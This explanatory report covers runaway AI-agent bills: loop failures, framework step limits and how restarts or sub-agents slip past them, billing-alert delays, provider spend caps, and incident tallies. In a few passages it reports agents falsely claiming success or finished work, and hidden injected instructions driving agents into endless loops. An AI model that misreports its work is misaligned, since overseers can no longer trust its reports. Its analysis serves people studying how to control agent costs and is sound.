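Another case in the study shows why a model's decision to stop may not be enough. Under pressure from a researcher, Ash announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but it still replied whenever someone new addressed it. The model had no way to make the program stop calling it.

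### Would it ask for help?

When an agent is stuck, passing the problem to a person is better than falling silent. Shapira and colleagues use a scale of autonomy on which a level 2 agent carries out defined sub-tasks alone, while a level 3 agent also recognises when a situation exceeds its competence and hands over control. They placed their agents at level 2.

Yet these agents tended to request detailed instructions even when their owners had told them to act independently. They were willing to ask for help but had difficulty knowing which situations required a person.

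In Cemri and colleagues' collection, 6.8% of failures were cases of an agent continuing with a wrong assumption instead of asking for clarification. One of their examples resembles a smaller version of the accounting incident. An agent responsible for a phone service did not tell its supervising agent the required format for usernames. The supervising agent could probably have saved the task by asking about the format, but it didn't, and the two went through repeated failed logins until the task collapsed.

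Bai and colleagues found that models tended to spend more tokens on programming problems that none of them solved, which is consistent with this. But those problems did have solutions, so trying harder was not clearly a mistake. A better test would mix solvable tasks with impossible ones and score agents on whether they could tell them apart, penalizing both needless attempts and needless requests for help. The requests should count because an agent that escalated every odd record would handle the impossible tasks correctly but be useless in an accounts department.

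Training may also push models towards persistence. Suppose developers give a model one point for completing a task and nothing otherwise, with no penalty for extra attempts. Trying again then has a higher expected reward than stopping, as long as there is some chance of success. In a business, each attempt costs money. If a bookkeeper could fix the record for $10, an attempt costing $3.33 is worth making only when its chance of success is above one in three. A model trained without a penalty for attempts might therefore learn habits that lose a business a lot of money. This argument is plausible, but none of the studies above tests it. Pipis and colleagues attribute loops to imperfect learning, which would produce them even if training didn't reward persistence.

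The same reward could encourage a model to give up and falsely report success. A developer surveyed for *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) pointed out that agents may report success even when the checks on their output fail, and Shapira and colleagues saw agents claim to have finished work that they hadn't. At the financial company, an agent that falsely reported the ledger as reconciled would have made very few API calls, and the error might have surfaced only at an audit.

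### Default limits in four frameworks

The main frameworks can all stop an agent after a set number of steps, so developers don't have to rely on the model to stop. But the frameworks count different things as steps, and their default limits differ widely. The last column of the table divides 15,000 by the default limit, assuming one paid call per counted step.

| Framework | What the limit counts | Default | Runs needed for 15,000 calls |
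|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Agent SDK | Turns | No limit | 1 |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Turns | 10 | 1,500 |
| Google Agent Development Kit | Model calls | 500 | 30 |
| LangGraph | Rounds of work | 25 | 600 |

By default, Anthropic's agent framework continues the loop until the model finishes on its own. Anthropic considers this fine for well-defined tasks but recommends a budget for agents in real use. The framework has a budget option, but it is off unless the developer sets it.

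OpenAI's framework raises an error when a run passes its limit, which is ten calls according to Tessl's copy of the documentation for version 0.6.0. A developer can replace the error with a closing message, for example that the agent couldn't finish and needs a narrower request. Ten calls by the accounting agent would have cost about $33 at the reported average.

Google's *Runtime Configuration* gives a default limit of 500 model calls per run. Setting the value to zero or below removes the limit, which Google does not recommend for agents in production. At $3.33 a call, 500 calls would cost about $1,670, which is still far too much for one bad field but only a thirtieth of the reported bill.

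LangGraph, made by the company LangChain, represents an agent's work as a network of functions and counts the rounds in which they run. Functions that run in parallel count as one round. At the previous section's estimate of 42 calls at once, an agent could therefore make 1,050 calls within the default limit of 25 rounds.

LangChain's help page on the error advises developers who hit that limit to look for an infinite loop if the program wasn't meant to go through many rounds. For complex programs, it recommends raising the limit, and its example raises it to 1,000. At 42 calls per round, the accounting agent would have reached 15,000 calls after about 357 rounds, well within the higher limit. Raising the limit is reasonable for a complex task, but it is also the quickest way to make the error go away.

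Nobody has reported whether the company used a framework, or which one. But a single agent making one paid call per step would have stopped long before 15,000 calls under three of these four defaults. Either the company had no effective limit, or the calls were spread out so that they did not all count toward it.

### How a run gets past its limit

Restarting is the simplest way around a limit. In *MaxTurnsExceeded error during agent tool execution*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer describes catching the turn-limit error and trying again, only to get the same error. The developer sensibly wanted to recover the agent's lost output. But if a program automatically starts a new run after each failure, a per-run limit doesn't cap the total across runs.

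Many companies use job schedulers that automatically restart failed jobs so that a crash or a network fault does not lose work. Thirty runs of 500 calls in an hour would need a restart only every two minutes. Each new run would probably meet the same bad record, and if it started with an empty history, it would have no trace of the earlier failures.

Continuing a conversation can have a similar effect without a crash. In Anthropic's framework, the turn count restarts when the program takes up a queued message. The spending total carries over between messages, but a command that clears the conversation resets it to zero.

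Sub-agents create another gap if each has its own limit. With a limit of ten turns, a main agent could start one sub-agent per turn, each of those could start ten more, and so on. Four levels of agents, including the main one, would make 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 = 11,110 model calls without any agent exceeding its limit. Anthropic's budget prevents this by counting sub-agents' spending towards the total. Once the total reaches the cap, the framework starts no new sub-agents and stops any still running in the background.

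A turn limit also does not count what a tool does within each turn. If each turn runs a function that sends 30 paid queries to a database, 500 turns produce 15,000 queries, which would account for nearly all of the spending.

A control outside the agent can count calls across several runs if it can link those runs together. LiteLLM's *Agent Iteration Budgets* describes one in a gateway, a program that sits between agents and model providers. The gateway counts the model calls made under each session label and refuses any above the limit. But if an agent restarts with a new label, its count starts again at zero. The refusal is also a standard "too many requests" response, so ordinary retry code waits and tries again.

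### A fault in the model or in the software?

*Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* has categories for faults in an agent's state and token handling, but some of the developers surveyed wanted a clearer place for agents that exhaust resources through repeated actions, needless tool calls or uncontrolled loops. These failures involve both a bad choice of action and a program that keeps carrying it out.

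One possible explanation is that the accounting agent had poor judgement. A competent bookkeeper would notice after two or three failures that the record was unusable, and a better model might have noticed too. Poor judgement would explain why the agent continued after the tool failed, and why it could have tried many different corrections without success. Pipis and colleagues' results on model size support the idea that better models would get stuck less often. Cemri and colleagues also found that, with the same software and tasks, GPT-4o had 39% fewer failures than Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the category that includes repetition.

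On the other reading, this was an ordinary bug. The formatting function could not handle missing data, and the loop had no effective exit, a mistake programmers were making long before language models existed. This reading explains the scale much better. A model can generate a request for another attempt, but it cannot make four paid calls a second for an hour unless the software lets it. Cemri and colleagues lean toward this view of agent failures in general. They changed the workflow and instructions of existing systems without changing the model, and task success rose by up to 15.6%, but many tasks still failed and the changes did not eliminate every kind of failure.

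Churchill's view is close to the second. He calls the agent "under-specified" because nobody had defined when it had gone too far. At his company, every job has to end as shipped, blocked or killed. The "blocked" option seems particularly useful because it lets an agent finish properly without having solved the problem.

He is less convincing when he argues that adversarial testing would not have caught the fault, since there was no adversary. *Bounded Autonomy* (2026), a paper on defending agents against attacks that waste resources, lists loops caused by errors as one of three representative attack strategies. Shapira and colleagues also cite earlier work in which hidden instructions drove agents into endless loops with a success rate above 80%. Attackers deliberately create the condition that the accounting agent met by accident, so a tester imitating an attacker could have made the formatting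 tool fail and watched what the agent did.

The model may even have had little to do with the loop. If a scheduler kept restarting the job, or a tool kept repeating its own queries, the model might have behaved sensibly in each short run. The high call rate fits this explanation fairly well, though Churchill's phrase "reasoning loop" does not. The company's logs would probably show the cause. Thousands of identical requests would point to retry code, while a long series of different corrections would point to the model. Engineers could also replay the bad record with another model in the same software, and then with the original model and a working turn limit.

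Based on what is public, the software around the model explains more of the bill than the model itself does. Suppose a model handles 99.9% of unfixable records properly and a company's ledger produces 100 of them a day. The model will mishandle one about every ten days. A better model would make these mistakes rarer, but the surrounding software would determine whether each one lost the company $30 or $50,000.

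## Why do cloud budgets and billing alerts fail to stop such a bill?

A cloud provider can log a customer's API call within minutes, but it usually takes hours to add the cost to the customer's account. Ordinary budgets and billing alerts rely on those costs, so an agent that spends $50,000 in under an hour can finish before the first charge appears.

### From a paid call to an alert

Suppose the accounting agent makes a paid call at 10:05 on a Monday morning. The service that handles the call logs it and measures the usage, which is known as metering. It then sends the usage record to the provider's billing system, which applies prices and adds the charge to a running total. A budget tool periodically compares this total with the budget the customer has set. If the total has passed a threshold, such as 80% of the budget, the tool sends an email.

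The published delays in the table come from AWS (Amazon's cloud business), Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets*, and Microsoft's *Tutorial* on budgets for Azure, its cloud service. Google Cloud's middle entry refers to status messages that a customer's own software can receive. It comes from documentation quoted in a forum thread, *How to trigger GCP budget alerts on daily basis*.

| Stage | AWS | Google Cloud | Microsoft Azure |
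|---|---|---|---|
| Costs appear in billing data | Updated at least once a day | Usually within a day, sometimes later | 8–24 hours after use |
| Budget tool takes in new costs | Up to three times a day, typically 8–12 hours apart | Status messages several times a day | Every 24 hours |
| Alert goes out | With the updated data | When costs pass a threshold | Normally within an hour of the check |

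None of the three gives a separate time for metering. Microsoft says each Azure service reports its usage on its own schedule, so some charges appear sooner than others. Microsoft updates its estimate of the month's charges six times a day and can keep adjusting it for about three days after the month ends.

If the loop ran on Azure from 10:00 to 11:00 on Monday, the earliest alert would arrive at about 18:00 that day. With the longest published delays, the last charges would appear at 11:00 on Tuesday, the budget tool would check them by 11:00 on Wednesday, and the alert email would arrive by noon that day.

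AWS updates budgets every 8 to 12 hours, so an update has roughly a one-in-ten chance of happening during an hour-long loop. Even then, the update would help only if it included calls from the past few minutes, which is unlikely. AWS warns customers that their costs may keep rising past a threshold before it can notify them.

Somebody also has to read the alert email. *A billing alert is not a spending limit* (Heaton, 2026) gives the example of an alert that arrives at midnight on a Saturday and sits unread until Monday.

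Even with faster data, the spending might not have triggered an alert, because budgets usually cover a month or more. $50,000 is 2.5% of a $2 million monthly cloud budget and may not cross any threshold. AWS also sends each alert on actual costs only once per budget period, so a company that got its 80% warning the day before a loop started won't get another at that level. Customers can set alerts on forecast costs instead, but AWS needs about five weeks of usage data before it can make a forecast.

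All three providers let customers attach an automatic response to a budget. AWS can apply a policy that stops an account from creating new resources, and Azure can start a customer's own automation. Google Cloud's *Create, edit, or delete budgets and budget alerts* describes using budget messages to disable billing for a project. These responses don't wait for a person, but they still depend on cost data that arrives late. Other automation can also undo them. AWS warns that if a budget action stops a server in an automatically scaling group, the scaling service will restart or replace the server unless a second action removes the service's permission to do so.

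### Activity logs are faster than cost data

InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (July 2026) reports that CloudTrail, the AWS activity log, shows a call to an AI model within minutes, but the cost appears in billing data about a day later. The article covers two incidents, one involving a runaway agent on the hobbyist network DN42 and the other a theft of access to Bedrock, the AWS service for AI models. In both, the customers learned of the spending from card charges. InfoQ recommends setting alerts on what an agent does, such as calling a model or renting a large server, and keeping budgets as a backstop.

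In the accounting case, the agent averaged about 250 calls a minute, so it would have passed an alert threshold of 1,000 calls an hour after four minutes. If the calls took another five minutes to appear in the log, the alert would have gone out when the bill was about $7,500. If an engineer then needed 20 minutes to find and stop the agent, the final bill would have been about $24,000, slightly less than half the reported total.

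But a count of calls doesn't show how much they cost. A thousand calls at a tenth of a cent each cost $1, and a thousand at $3.33 each cost $3,330. A low threshold will set off alarms about cheap work, and a high one may miss a small number of very expensive calls. A company can get a rough dollar figure by multiplying usage by list prices.

Google Cloud now does something similar for its spending caps. It estimates costs from list prices, ignoring the customer's discounts and credits, and can act on that estimate well before the actual charge reaches a report. Part of the billing delay therefore comes from calculating the exact price, which isn't needed to detect runaway spending.

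### Alerts, anomaly detection, quotas and caps

Billing alerts compare spending with a fixed amount, while anomaly detection compares it with the customer's usual pattern, so anomaly detection is better at spotting a $50,000 jump that is small relative to the monthly budget. In August, AWS (2026) extended its anomaly detection to models that other companies, such as Anthropic, offer through Bedrock. *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls* (Nambi, 2026) announced a Google Cloud version for AI services that looks for unusual daily costs before the final figures arrive and lists the three items contributing most to the rise. Both tools send alerts but do not block further calls.

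Unlike billing alerts, request quotas (also called rate limits) block calls once a customer has used a set number of requests or tokens in a given period. A provider can count requests as they arrive without knowing what they cost, so it can enforce a quota much faster than a budget. Anthropic's *Rate limits* lists reducing unintentional overspending as one purpose of its quotas, along with sharing capacity fairly.

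A quota, though, limits the rate of spending, not the total. A limit of 60 calls a minute would have held the accounting agent to 3,600 calls an hour, or about $12,000 at the average price. If nobody had stopped it, the loop would still have reached $50,000 in a little over four hours. A limit of 300 calls a minute would probably not have affected it. Customers with heavy workloads can ask Anthropic for higher limits, so a quota that fits a large company's normal traffic may be too high to slow a runaway loop.

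With a spending cap, the provider refuses new paid use once recorded spending reaches the chosen amount, until the next period begins or the customer raises the limit. Caps also rely on cost data, so they work better the faster the provider can estimate the cost.

### What providers offer in late 2026

Large providers added several caps in 2026. The software company Torii counted five new spending controls across major AI and cloud services between 18 June and 26 August, though it says the number depends on what one includes.

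OpenAI first offered caps on project spending in May 2024. The developer Simon Willison (2024) welcomed them because he could publish an experimental service without risking "accidental bankruptcy" if it became popular. Later, in *Project limits not being respected*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer described setting a $1 limit, receiving a warning email when spending passed it, and still being able to make calls. OpenAI's support staff confirmed that the limits no longer blocked further usage.

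Torii dates the return of hard limits to 22 July 2026. According to OpenAI's *Spend limits*, customers can now set a spend limit for a whole organisation or a single project, but it only triggers alerts unless they turn on enforcement. Anthropic gives each of its standard usage tiers a monthly cap, and customers can set a lower one.

Google Cloud launched a public preview of spend caps on 28 July. Each cap covers one service in one project for a calendar month. Caps are available for the Gemini API, Google's platform for building AI agents, and two services that run customers' code. They don't cover BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, so a cap would not have stopped the accounting agent if its expensive calls were BigQuery queries. Google Cloud says that if a customer lifts a cap after it has taken effect, the cap won't take effect again that month unless the customer raises the amount.

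Google's *Billing* describes two further types of cap for developers who use Gemini models through AI Studio. Developers can set a limit for each project, and Google sets one for the whole account based on its payment history. The account limit is $250 a month on the first paid tier, $2,000 on the second, and $20,000 to $100,000 on the third. Accounts move up automatically, and the third tier requires only $1,000 in payments and 30 days since the first payment. New customers are therefore much better protected than established ones. Accounts that pay by invoice, as large companies often do, can't use either cap.

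AWS is gradually introducing spend limits of $20 a month or more for new customers. When a project's spending reaches its limit, AWS pauses the project and stops all its resources. Customers can also choose gentler controls that act four to seven days before AWS expects a project to reach its limit. These controls may help when costs rise slowly, but they can hardly help with a loop that lasts less than an hour.

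At its annual conference on 1 December, AWS announced Bedrock Gateway, which lets a company set dollar budgets for users, groups and applications. Goldstuck's *AWS re:Invent* quotes AWS chief executive Matt Garman describing each budget as "enforced before a request ever gets to the model". Bedrock Gateway would suit the accounting case well if the agent's calls went to models, but CIOL's *AWS Targets Faster Application Launches and Lower AI Costs for Scaling Businesses* (2026) reports that only selected customers can use it so far.

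Microsoft says that passing a threshold in a standard Azure budget sends notifications but doesn't affect resources or stop consumption unless the customer has built an automatic response.

The incident has no published date, and the accounting agent may well have run before OpenAI restored its hard limits or Google Cloud launched its caps. The company could have built its own limit, but it may not have been able to set one in its billing settings.

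### How far spending can run past a cap

A cap can overshoot because the provider needs time to update the total and because it usually lets calls already in progress finish. For a program that spends at a steady rate,

overshoot ≈ spending per minute × delay in minutes + cost of calls still running

Google's project spending caps for the Gemini API can take effect around ten minutes late. At the accounting agent's rate of $833 a minute, that delay would allow another $8,330 of spending. If 42 calls were still running when the cap took effect, finishing them could add about $140. With a $1,000 cap, the final bill would have been about $9,500, less than a fifth of the bill Mandiant reported.

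Cloudflare's *Spend limits* describes a much shorter gap. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, runs a gateway that compares recorded spending with the limit before passing each request to a model provider. But it records a request's cost only after the request finishes, so several requests sent together can all pass the check before any of their costs count. The accounting agent might overshoot its limit by around $140, plus whatever it spends while the gateway updates its records.

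| Control | Refuses further use? | Published delay | Possible extra spending at $833 a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, Google Cloud and Azure budget alerts | No | Hours to days | The rest of the $50,000 |
| Google Cloud spend cap | Yes, for one service in one project | Minutes | $833 per minute |
| Google project cap for the Gemini API | Yes | Up to about 10 minutes | About $8,330, plus running calls |
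| OpenAI hard limit | Yes, if enforced | No figure; a "small amount" of extra usage | Unknown |
| AWS spend limit | Yes, for the whole project | No figure | Unknown |
| Cloudflare gateway limit | Yes | Until running calls finish | About $140 |

AWS describes its spend limit as the most a customer will pay for a project each month before tax, but usage can apparently still exceed the limit. A comparison of AWS's service terms before and after the feature's launch shows a new clause that lets AWS withdraw the feature from customers who repeatedly exceed their limits (ConductAtlas, 2026).

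In an older forum thread, *Default organization does not take organization rate limits into account*, a user reported that OpenAI spending reached $820 despite a $400 hard limit. This is one customer's complaint about an earlier system, so it doesn't show how well the current limits work. Still, a fast agent could run up a large bill during even a short delay in enforcing a limit.

The size of a monthly cap often matters more than the delay. Suppose a project normally costs $100,000 a month and the company sets the cap at $150,000 to allow for busy periods. On the second day of the month, an agent could spend $50,000 in an hour without nearing the cap. The cap would take effect only weeks later, when it might block the project's ordinary work. An agent has less room to overspend in a smaller project with a smaller cap.

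### Should a provider switch off a customer that spends too much?

A spending cap can do more damage than the bill it prevents. If an online shop suddenly becomes popular, its cloud costs rise with its sales, and a cap might take it offline when sales are highest. Help Net Security's *AWS's new sign-up gives accounts spend caps, email invites, and agent-set permissions* (2026) raises this problem and advises customers with live public services to find out what a pause would do before relying on the limit. OpenAI also warns that its hard limits can interrupt production traffic. An attacker could try to take a service down by sending it enough expensive requests to use up its budget.

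The danger is greater when a cap covers everything in a project. AWS recommends its spend limits mainly for experiments and learning, and for live systems only where a short pause is acceptable. Under its terms, the limits aren't intended for critical systems or regulated content. If a customer leaves a project paused for 90 days, AWS permanently deletes the data. One of the optional early controls can also delete a customised AI model, which the customer would have to train again.

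Cost data can also be wrong. On 17 July 2026, an AWS customer who normally paid about five cents a month received alerts showing a bill of $2.5 billion. Toohey (2026) reports in *An AWS bug turned a 5-cent bill into $2.5 billion* that the customer had only one storage container, untouched since 2023. Another customer saw an estimated bill of $2.5 trillion against a budget of $3,000.

AWS engineers traced the fault to wrong unit prices in the system that estimates bills, according to iTnews' *Shocked AWS customers receive astronomical bill estimates* (2026). AWS paused the estimates to stop them climbing further and tried to undo a recent software change, but the problem remained. It then began replacing the bad figures and had corrected most affected accounts by the following night, Australian time. The actual charges were never that high, but automatically stopping every account whose estimate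 passed its budget would have shut down working systems around the world.

The fault could also have let a runaway agent keep spending unnoticed, because a control that relied on AWS's estimates would have received no new figures while AWS had them paused.

A cap can also block a single customer who hasn't reached it. In a post on Google's developer forum, *429 RESOURCE_EXHAUSTED “monthly spending cap exceeded” despite cap set to ¥20,000* (2026), a developer reported that the Gemini API had refused requests for about 15 hours although the project had used less than half of its cap. The post doesn't establish the cause.

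Willison nevertheless wants hard caps to be the default on "pretty much everything". Heaton reports that Willison argued in October 2026 that coding assistants make it easy to start software that calls paid services without noticing what it does. He thinks warning emails "will not cut it". A default cap would mainly protect people who don't yet know they need one. A business that can't tolerate an interruption could still raise the cap or turn it off.

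Providers can also make a shut-off less harmful. Google Cloud's caps pause one service in one project and leave data and other services alone, although recovery may take up to an hour after the customer lifts the cap. A provider could also guard against pricing errors by checking usage before acting on a sudden rise in cost. The five-cent customer's storage hadn't changed, so a $2.5 billion bill should have looked like an error. By contrast, the accounting agent's 15,000 calls would have appeared in both the usage records and the costs.

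Spending caps are hardest to justify for systems that serve customers directly. A financial company can lose more than $50,000 if its payment processing is offline for an hour, so a cap on the whole account would be reckless. But ledger reconciliation can usually wait until the next morning, so if the company had run the agent in its own project with its own cap, a false alarm would only have delayed some bookkeeping. Letting the agent continue also hurt the business, because the loop disrupted live transactions.

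## How common are runaway agent bills, and how large do they get?

No reliable figure exists for how often agents run up bills like the accounting agent's. The publicly known accidents range from just under $500 to $1.8 million, excluding an unconfirmed story about $500 million. The accounting agent's $50,000 falls in the middle of that range, but the agent spent it about a hundred times as fast as in any other accident with a known amount and duration.

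The table lists these cases and leaves out thefts. The row for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, comes only from Cross (2026), *OpenAI Agent Spends $78,000 Unsupervised, Deletes Logs*.

| Case | Date | Amount | Duration | Reported cause | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting agent | Published September 2026 | About $50,000 | Under an hour | Loop after a bad record | Mandiant, through two retellings |
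| DN42 network scan | May 2026 | $6,531, later cut to $1,894 | About a day | Oversized servers, deployed repeatedly | Blog post by a member of the network |
| Amazon author matching | Reported 2026 | $1.8 million | Five months unnoticed | Not specified | Financial Times, from internal discussions |
| Amazon auditing tool | Reported 2026 | $541,000 | Not given | Not specified | Same |
| Amazon delivery project | Reported 2026 | $134,000 | Over two weeks unnoticed | Not specified | Same |
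| Codex tasks | July 2026 | About $78,000 | Not given | One prompt led to 826 tasks | One news article, with an estimated cost |
| GetOnStack research agents | 2025 | $47,000 | 11 days | Two agents questioning each other | The company's own story, with figures that don't add up |
| Maxio chief executive | Reported August 2026 | $1,000 | A weekend | Agent's mistakes and drift | Interview with the person who paid |
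| Semafor journalist | Summer 2026 | Just under $500 | Up to about a month | Loop that reviewed the same data | Account by the person who paid |
| Unnamed company | Reported May 2026 | $500 million | A month | No limits on employees' use | One unnamed consultant |

### The accidents with the best evidence

DN42 is a hobbyist network whose members practise running the technology behind the internet's main routes. On 9 May 2026, an agent with the username JertLinc3522 asked a DN42 administrator to register it so it could build an index of the network. Its user had given it until the following week, when its AWS key would expire. Lan Tian's *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (2026), the original account, was posted on 13 May and includes messages from the agent and the network's members.

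The agent planned to scan the network at 20 gigabits a second. According to InfoQ, it chose five AWS servers with 48 virtual processors each and added load balancers, which spread traffic between servers. Members of the network estimated that a $5-a-month server could have done the job. The agent then repeatedly reapplied its deployment template, and AWS created duplicates of the whole setup. The operator noticed about a day later, when AWS charged $6,531.30 to their card.

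Cross (2026), in *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network*, attributes most of the bill to these duplicates and reports that the agent was retrying after errors, which would make the case very similar to the accounting one. But Cross also identifies Lan Tian as the agent's operator, when Lan Tian was writing about somebody else's agent. That basic mistake is a reason to be careful with both the detail about retries and the Codex estimate.

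Duplicate servers add to the bill for as long as they run, whereas a repeated call is charged only once. If an agent adds another setup every h hours, and each costs r dollars an hour, the total after t hours is roughly rt²/(2h). With a $10-an-hour setup added every hour, the bill reaches about $2,880 after a day and four times that after two days, compared with $240 and $480 for a single setup. The charges continue after the agent is shut down, until somebody removes the servers.

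The smallest bill in the table comes from an agent stuck in a loop. Albergotti (2026), in *AI makes mistakes, too*, describes asking Codex to revive a project after a software glitch had erased its chats. The agent kept reviewing the same data on a computer at home while Albergotti was travelling in Europe. OpenAI automatically topped up the account by $5 at a time, on some days more than 20 times. Prepaid credit would normally have limited the loss by running out, but the top-ups kept replenishing it.

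Branden Jenkins, chief executive of the software company Maxio, had a similar arrangement, with top-ups of $1,000. He checked his phone at dinner and found that a weekend of coding had cost $1,000 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *This CEO was out to dinner when he caught his AI agent*). He blamed the agent's mistakes and conversations that drifted from what he wanted. He had no spending limit, although most of his staff did.

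These two bills became public because one person was a technology journalist and the other was willing to give Fortune an interview. Bills of this size are probably much more common than the table suggests, since few people who lose $500 to a loop have reason to publicize the loss.

Amazon's overruns are far larger. *Amazon spent $1.8 million on a failed AI project*, by Jacobs, summarises the Financial Times's review of internal discussions about several projects. The largest project used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet to match information about authors with product listings. It went 860% over budget and failed. If the $1.8 million in the title is the total spent, the original budget was about $187,500 and the overrun was about $1.6 million. Senior engineers called such errors "catastrophically expensive" and said similar mistakes in conventional software had been "trivially cheap".

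The reports don't establish that an agent got stuck in any of the three projects. The Next Web's *Amazon spent $1.8m on a Claude job that failed* mentions a retry loop that keeps sending the same prompt and a job that processes the whole catalogue instead of a sample, but only as general examples of mistakes that can produce such a bill, not as findings about Amazon. The three cases are good evidence that unnoticed AI spending can reach seven figures, but weaker evidence about runaway agents.

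Amazon objected to the examples, calling them "small, isolated", and said it was still learning how to use the technology efficiently. The overruns were indeed small for a company of its size. The Next Web reports that Amazon has roughly 300,000 corporate employees and quarterly revenue above $180 billion, so the three overruns together equal less than two minutes of revenue. Other large companies may well have had similar overruns that nobody passed to a newspaper.

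### Where the $47,000 and $500 million stories came from

The story of the $47,000 agent bill comes from GetOnStack, a company that builds infrastructure for agents. It wrote in 2025 that it had deployed four agents to help users research market data. One agent asked another for help, the second asked the first for clarification, and the exchange ran unnoticed for 11 days. In *The Agent That Spent $47K on Itself*, Anhaia traces the story from a Medium post to the news site Tech Startups, which covered it in November 2025.

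The company was also preparing to sell a platform that would deploy agents with built-in spending and loop limits. ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) warns that GetOnStack's account is also a product pitch. The account could still be true, since a team that had suffered an expensive failure might build a product to prevent the next one.

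The figures are inconsistent, which is a bigger problem. GetOnStack's weekly costs were $127, $891, $6,240 and $18,400, which add up to $25,658, so no 11-day period within those four weeks could have cost $47,000. If the loop ended with the fourth week, it started during the third, after weekly costs had already risen sevenfold. The missing $21,000 or so might have come from a fifth week or from something other than model calls, but ZenML and Anhaia both repeat the weekly figures without explaining the gap.

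Other writers have changed the story. Carpenter (2026), in *How an AI Agent Ran Up a $47,000 Bill in 11 Days*, says all four agents were stuck in an infinite retry loop in November 2025. But according to ZenML's summary, GetOnStack spent six weeks building safeguards after the failure. If the company had finished them before Tech Startups covered the story, the loop must have ended by mid-October. Carpenter seems to have mistaken the month of the coverage for the month of the event. His article gives no source for the incident and later introduces his company's tool for metering agents' spending.

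GetOnStack probably had a costly loop, but how much it cost is uncertain. The company also described a fault that didn't involve a loop, in which agents reloaded entire sets of documentation with every request. They used 45,000 tokens instead of the expected 1,000, and cost $1,350 a day instead of the expected $30.

The $500 million story is much harder to check. It began with one sentence in Axios' *AI sticker shock hits corporate America* (2026), published on 28 May. An unnamed AI consultant told Axios that an unnamed client had spent half a billion dollars in a month after failing to limit employees' use of Claude. Five days later, Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) repeated the claim and described the client as a chief financial officer.

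Later versions of the story contain details that Axios did not report. Mint, an Indian newspaper, wrote that employees had favoured coding agents and other expensive automated work, and that the company had no live dashboards for monitoring use. In August, Lichtenberg wrote, without giving a source, that Amazon had reportedly spent the $500 million. This might be a mix-up with Amazon's other AI spending troubles, which were in the news by then.

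We can test whether a $500 million monthly bill is plausible. Mint puts Anthropic's annual revenue rate at $47 billion, or about $3.9 billion a month, so this one client would have accounted for about an eighth of Anthropic's monthly revenue. The same article puts Microsoft's monthly spending on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, at between $500 and $2,000 per engineer. At those rates, a company would need between 250,000 and a million engineers to spend $500 million in a month.

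Very few companies have that many employees who could use Claude, so the client must have been enormous or its employees must have used Claude far more than Microsoft's engineers did. A bill of half a million dollars would be easy to explain, since it would take only 250 to 1,000 engineers, but Axios printed the larger figure twice. Even if that figure is right, it is weak evidence of how large a bill like the accounting agent's can get, because Axios's source described employees using Claude without limits and did not mention a runaway agent.

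### What collections of incidents can count

*Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), published by the data-security company Cyera, is one of the larger collections of AI incidents. Halamish and Tokarev screened 7,246 publicly reported incidents from September 2023 to May 2026, using an AI model to clean and group the records and then reviewing the results by hand. They verified 344 incidents as relevant to businesses. In 188 of those, an AI system caused harm in a company's live systems without an attacker.

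The count for financial harm depends on which part of their page one reads. The text gives 19 cases and the chart gives 10. Both divide the same 137 cases of real-world damage by type:

| Type of damage | Count in text | Count in chart |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion and code destruction | 65 | 69 |
| Service disruption | 30 | 30 |
| Hidden corruption | 23 | 29 |
| Financial harm | 19 | 10 |
| Total | 137 | 138 |

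Unlike the chart's figures, the text's add up to the stated total. Halamish and Tokarev also use 65 for deletions elsewhere on the page, so 19 is the better figure for financial harm. The main categories are inconsistent too, because the 59 access failures, 22 data exposures and 137 cases of real damage add up to 218, not 188. Some incidents may belong to two categories, or the categories may include cases with an attacker, but the researchers don't explain the difference.

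Not all 19 cases are runaway bills, because the category also covers trading agents that lost money and events that moved markets. Some loops may be missing, because the service-disruption category includes systems that runaway agents brought down. The accounting agent both wasted money and disrupted transactions, so it could have gone into either category. The collection therefore contains perhaps a dozen runaway bills over 33 months. One of them may be GetOnStack's, since Halamish and Tokarev use a $47,000 incident as an example.

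They found 27 cases from January to November 2025 and a sharp rise from December, which they attribute to companies letting coding agents act unattended. That is plausible, but reports would also rise if more people used agents, even with no change in the risk per agent, or if journalists and developers took more interest in failures. Without knowing how many agents were running, we can't separate these explanations.

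Halamish and Tokarev report that every case of financial harm in their collection involved an agent with no limit and no way to break a loop. But an agent that hits a $200 limit rarely makes the news, so cases where limits worked would be missing from the data. To measure how much a limit helps, researchers would have to compare similar agents with and without one.

Halamish and Tokarev acknowledge that their data favours incidents dramatic enough for someone to report. Companies also have reasons to keep quiet about expensive mistakes, and an unnamed client is hard to match across sources. Collections and news reports can show that a kind of accident happens, how it happens and roughly how large it can get, but not how many agents ran for a year without trouble.

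Cases with similar amounts can also be mistaken for one another. In an August 2026 report, the infrastructure company StackGen mentioned a monthly AI bill that had risen from $5,000 to $50,000, which is a different case from the accounting agent's. In May 2026, The Register reported another bill, of $30,000, for Claude on Amazon Bedrock.

### Surveys with a denominator

Cognizant's *The fastest way to scale AI agents is to make their costs* (2026) reports that 97% of the organisations surveyed had seen an agent session exceed its expected cost or activity, and that in 36% a runaway session had materially affected the budget or operations. The consultancy surveyed 250 people who manage technology spending in the United States, Britain and India, all at director level or above and at companies with revenue of at least $500 million.

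The 36% is more useful than the 97%, because almost any company that uses agents will at some point have a session that costs more than expected. A material effect is closer to what happened in the accounting case, although Cognizant doesn't give a dollar threshold and respondents may have used very different ones. The uncertainty is also larger than the margin of about six percentage points either way for a random sample of 250, because these respondents were people who answered an email invitation and had a good view of their company's AI use.

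The denominator is companies, not agent sessions. If every session has the same small chance p of running away, the chance that a company has had at least one runaway after n sessions is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

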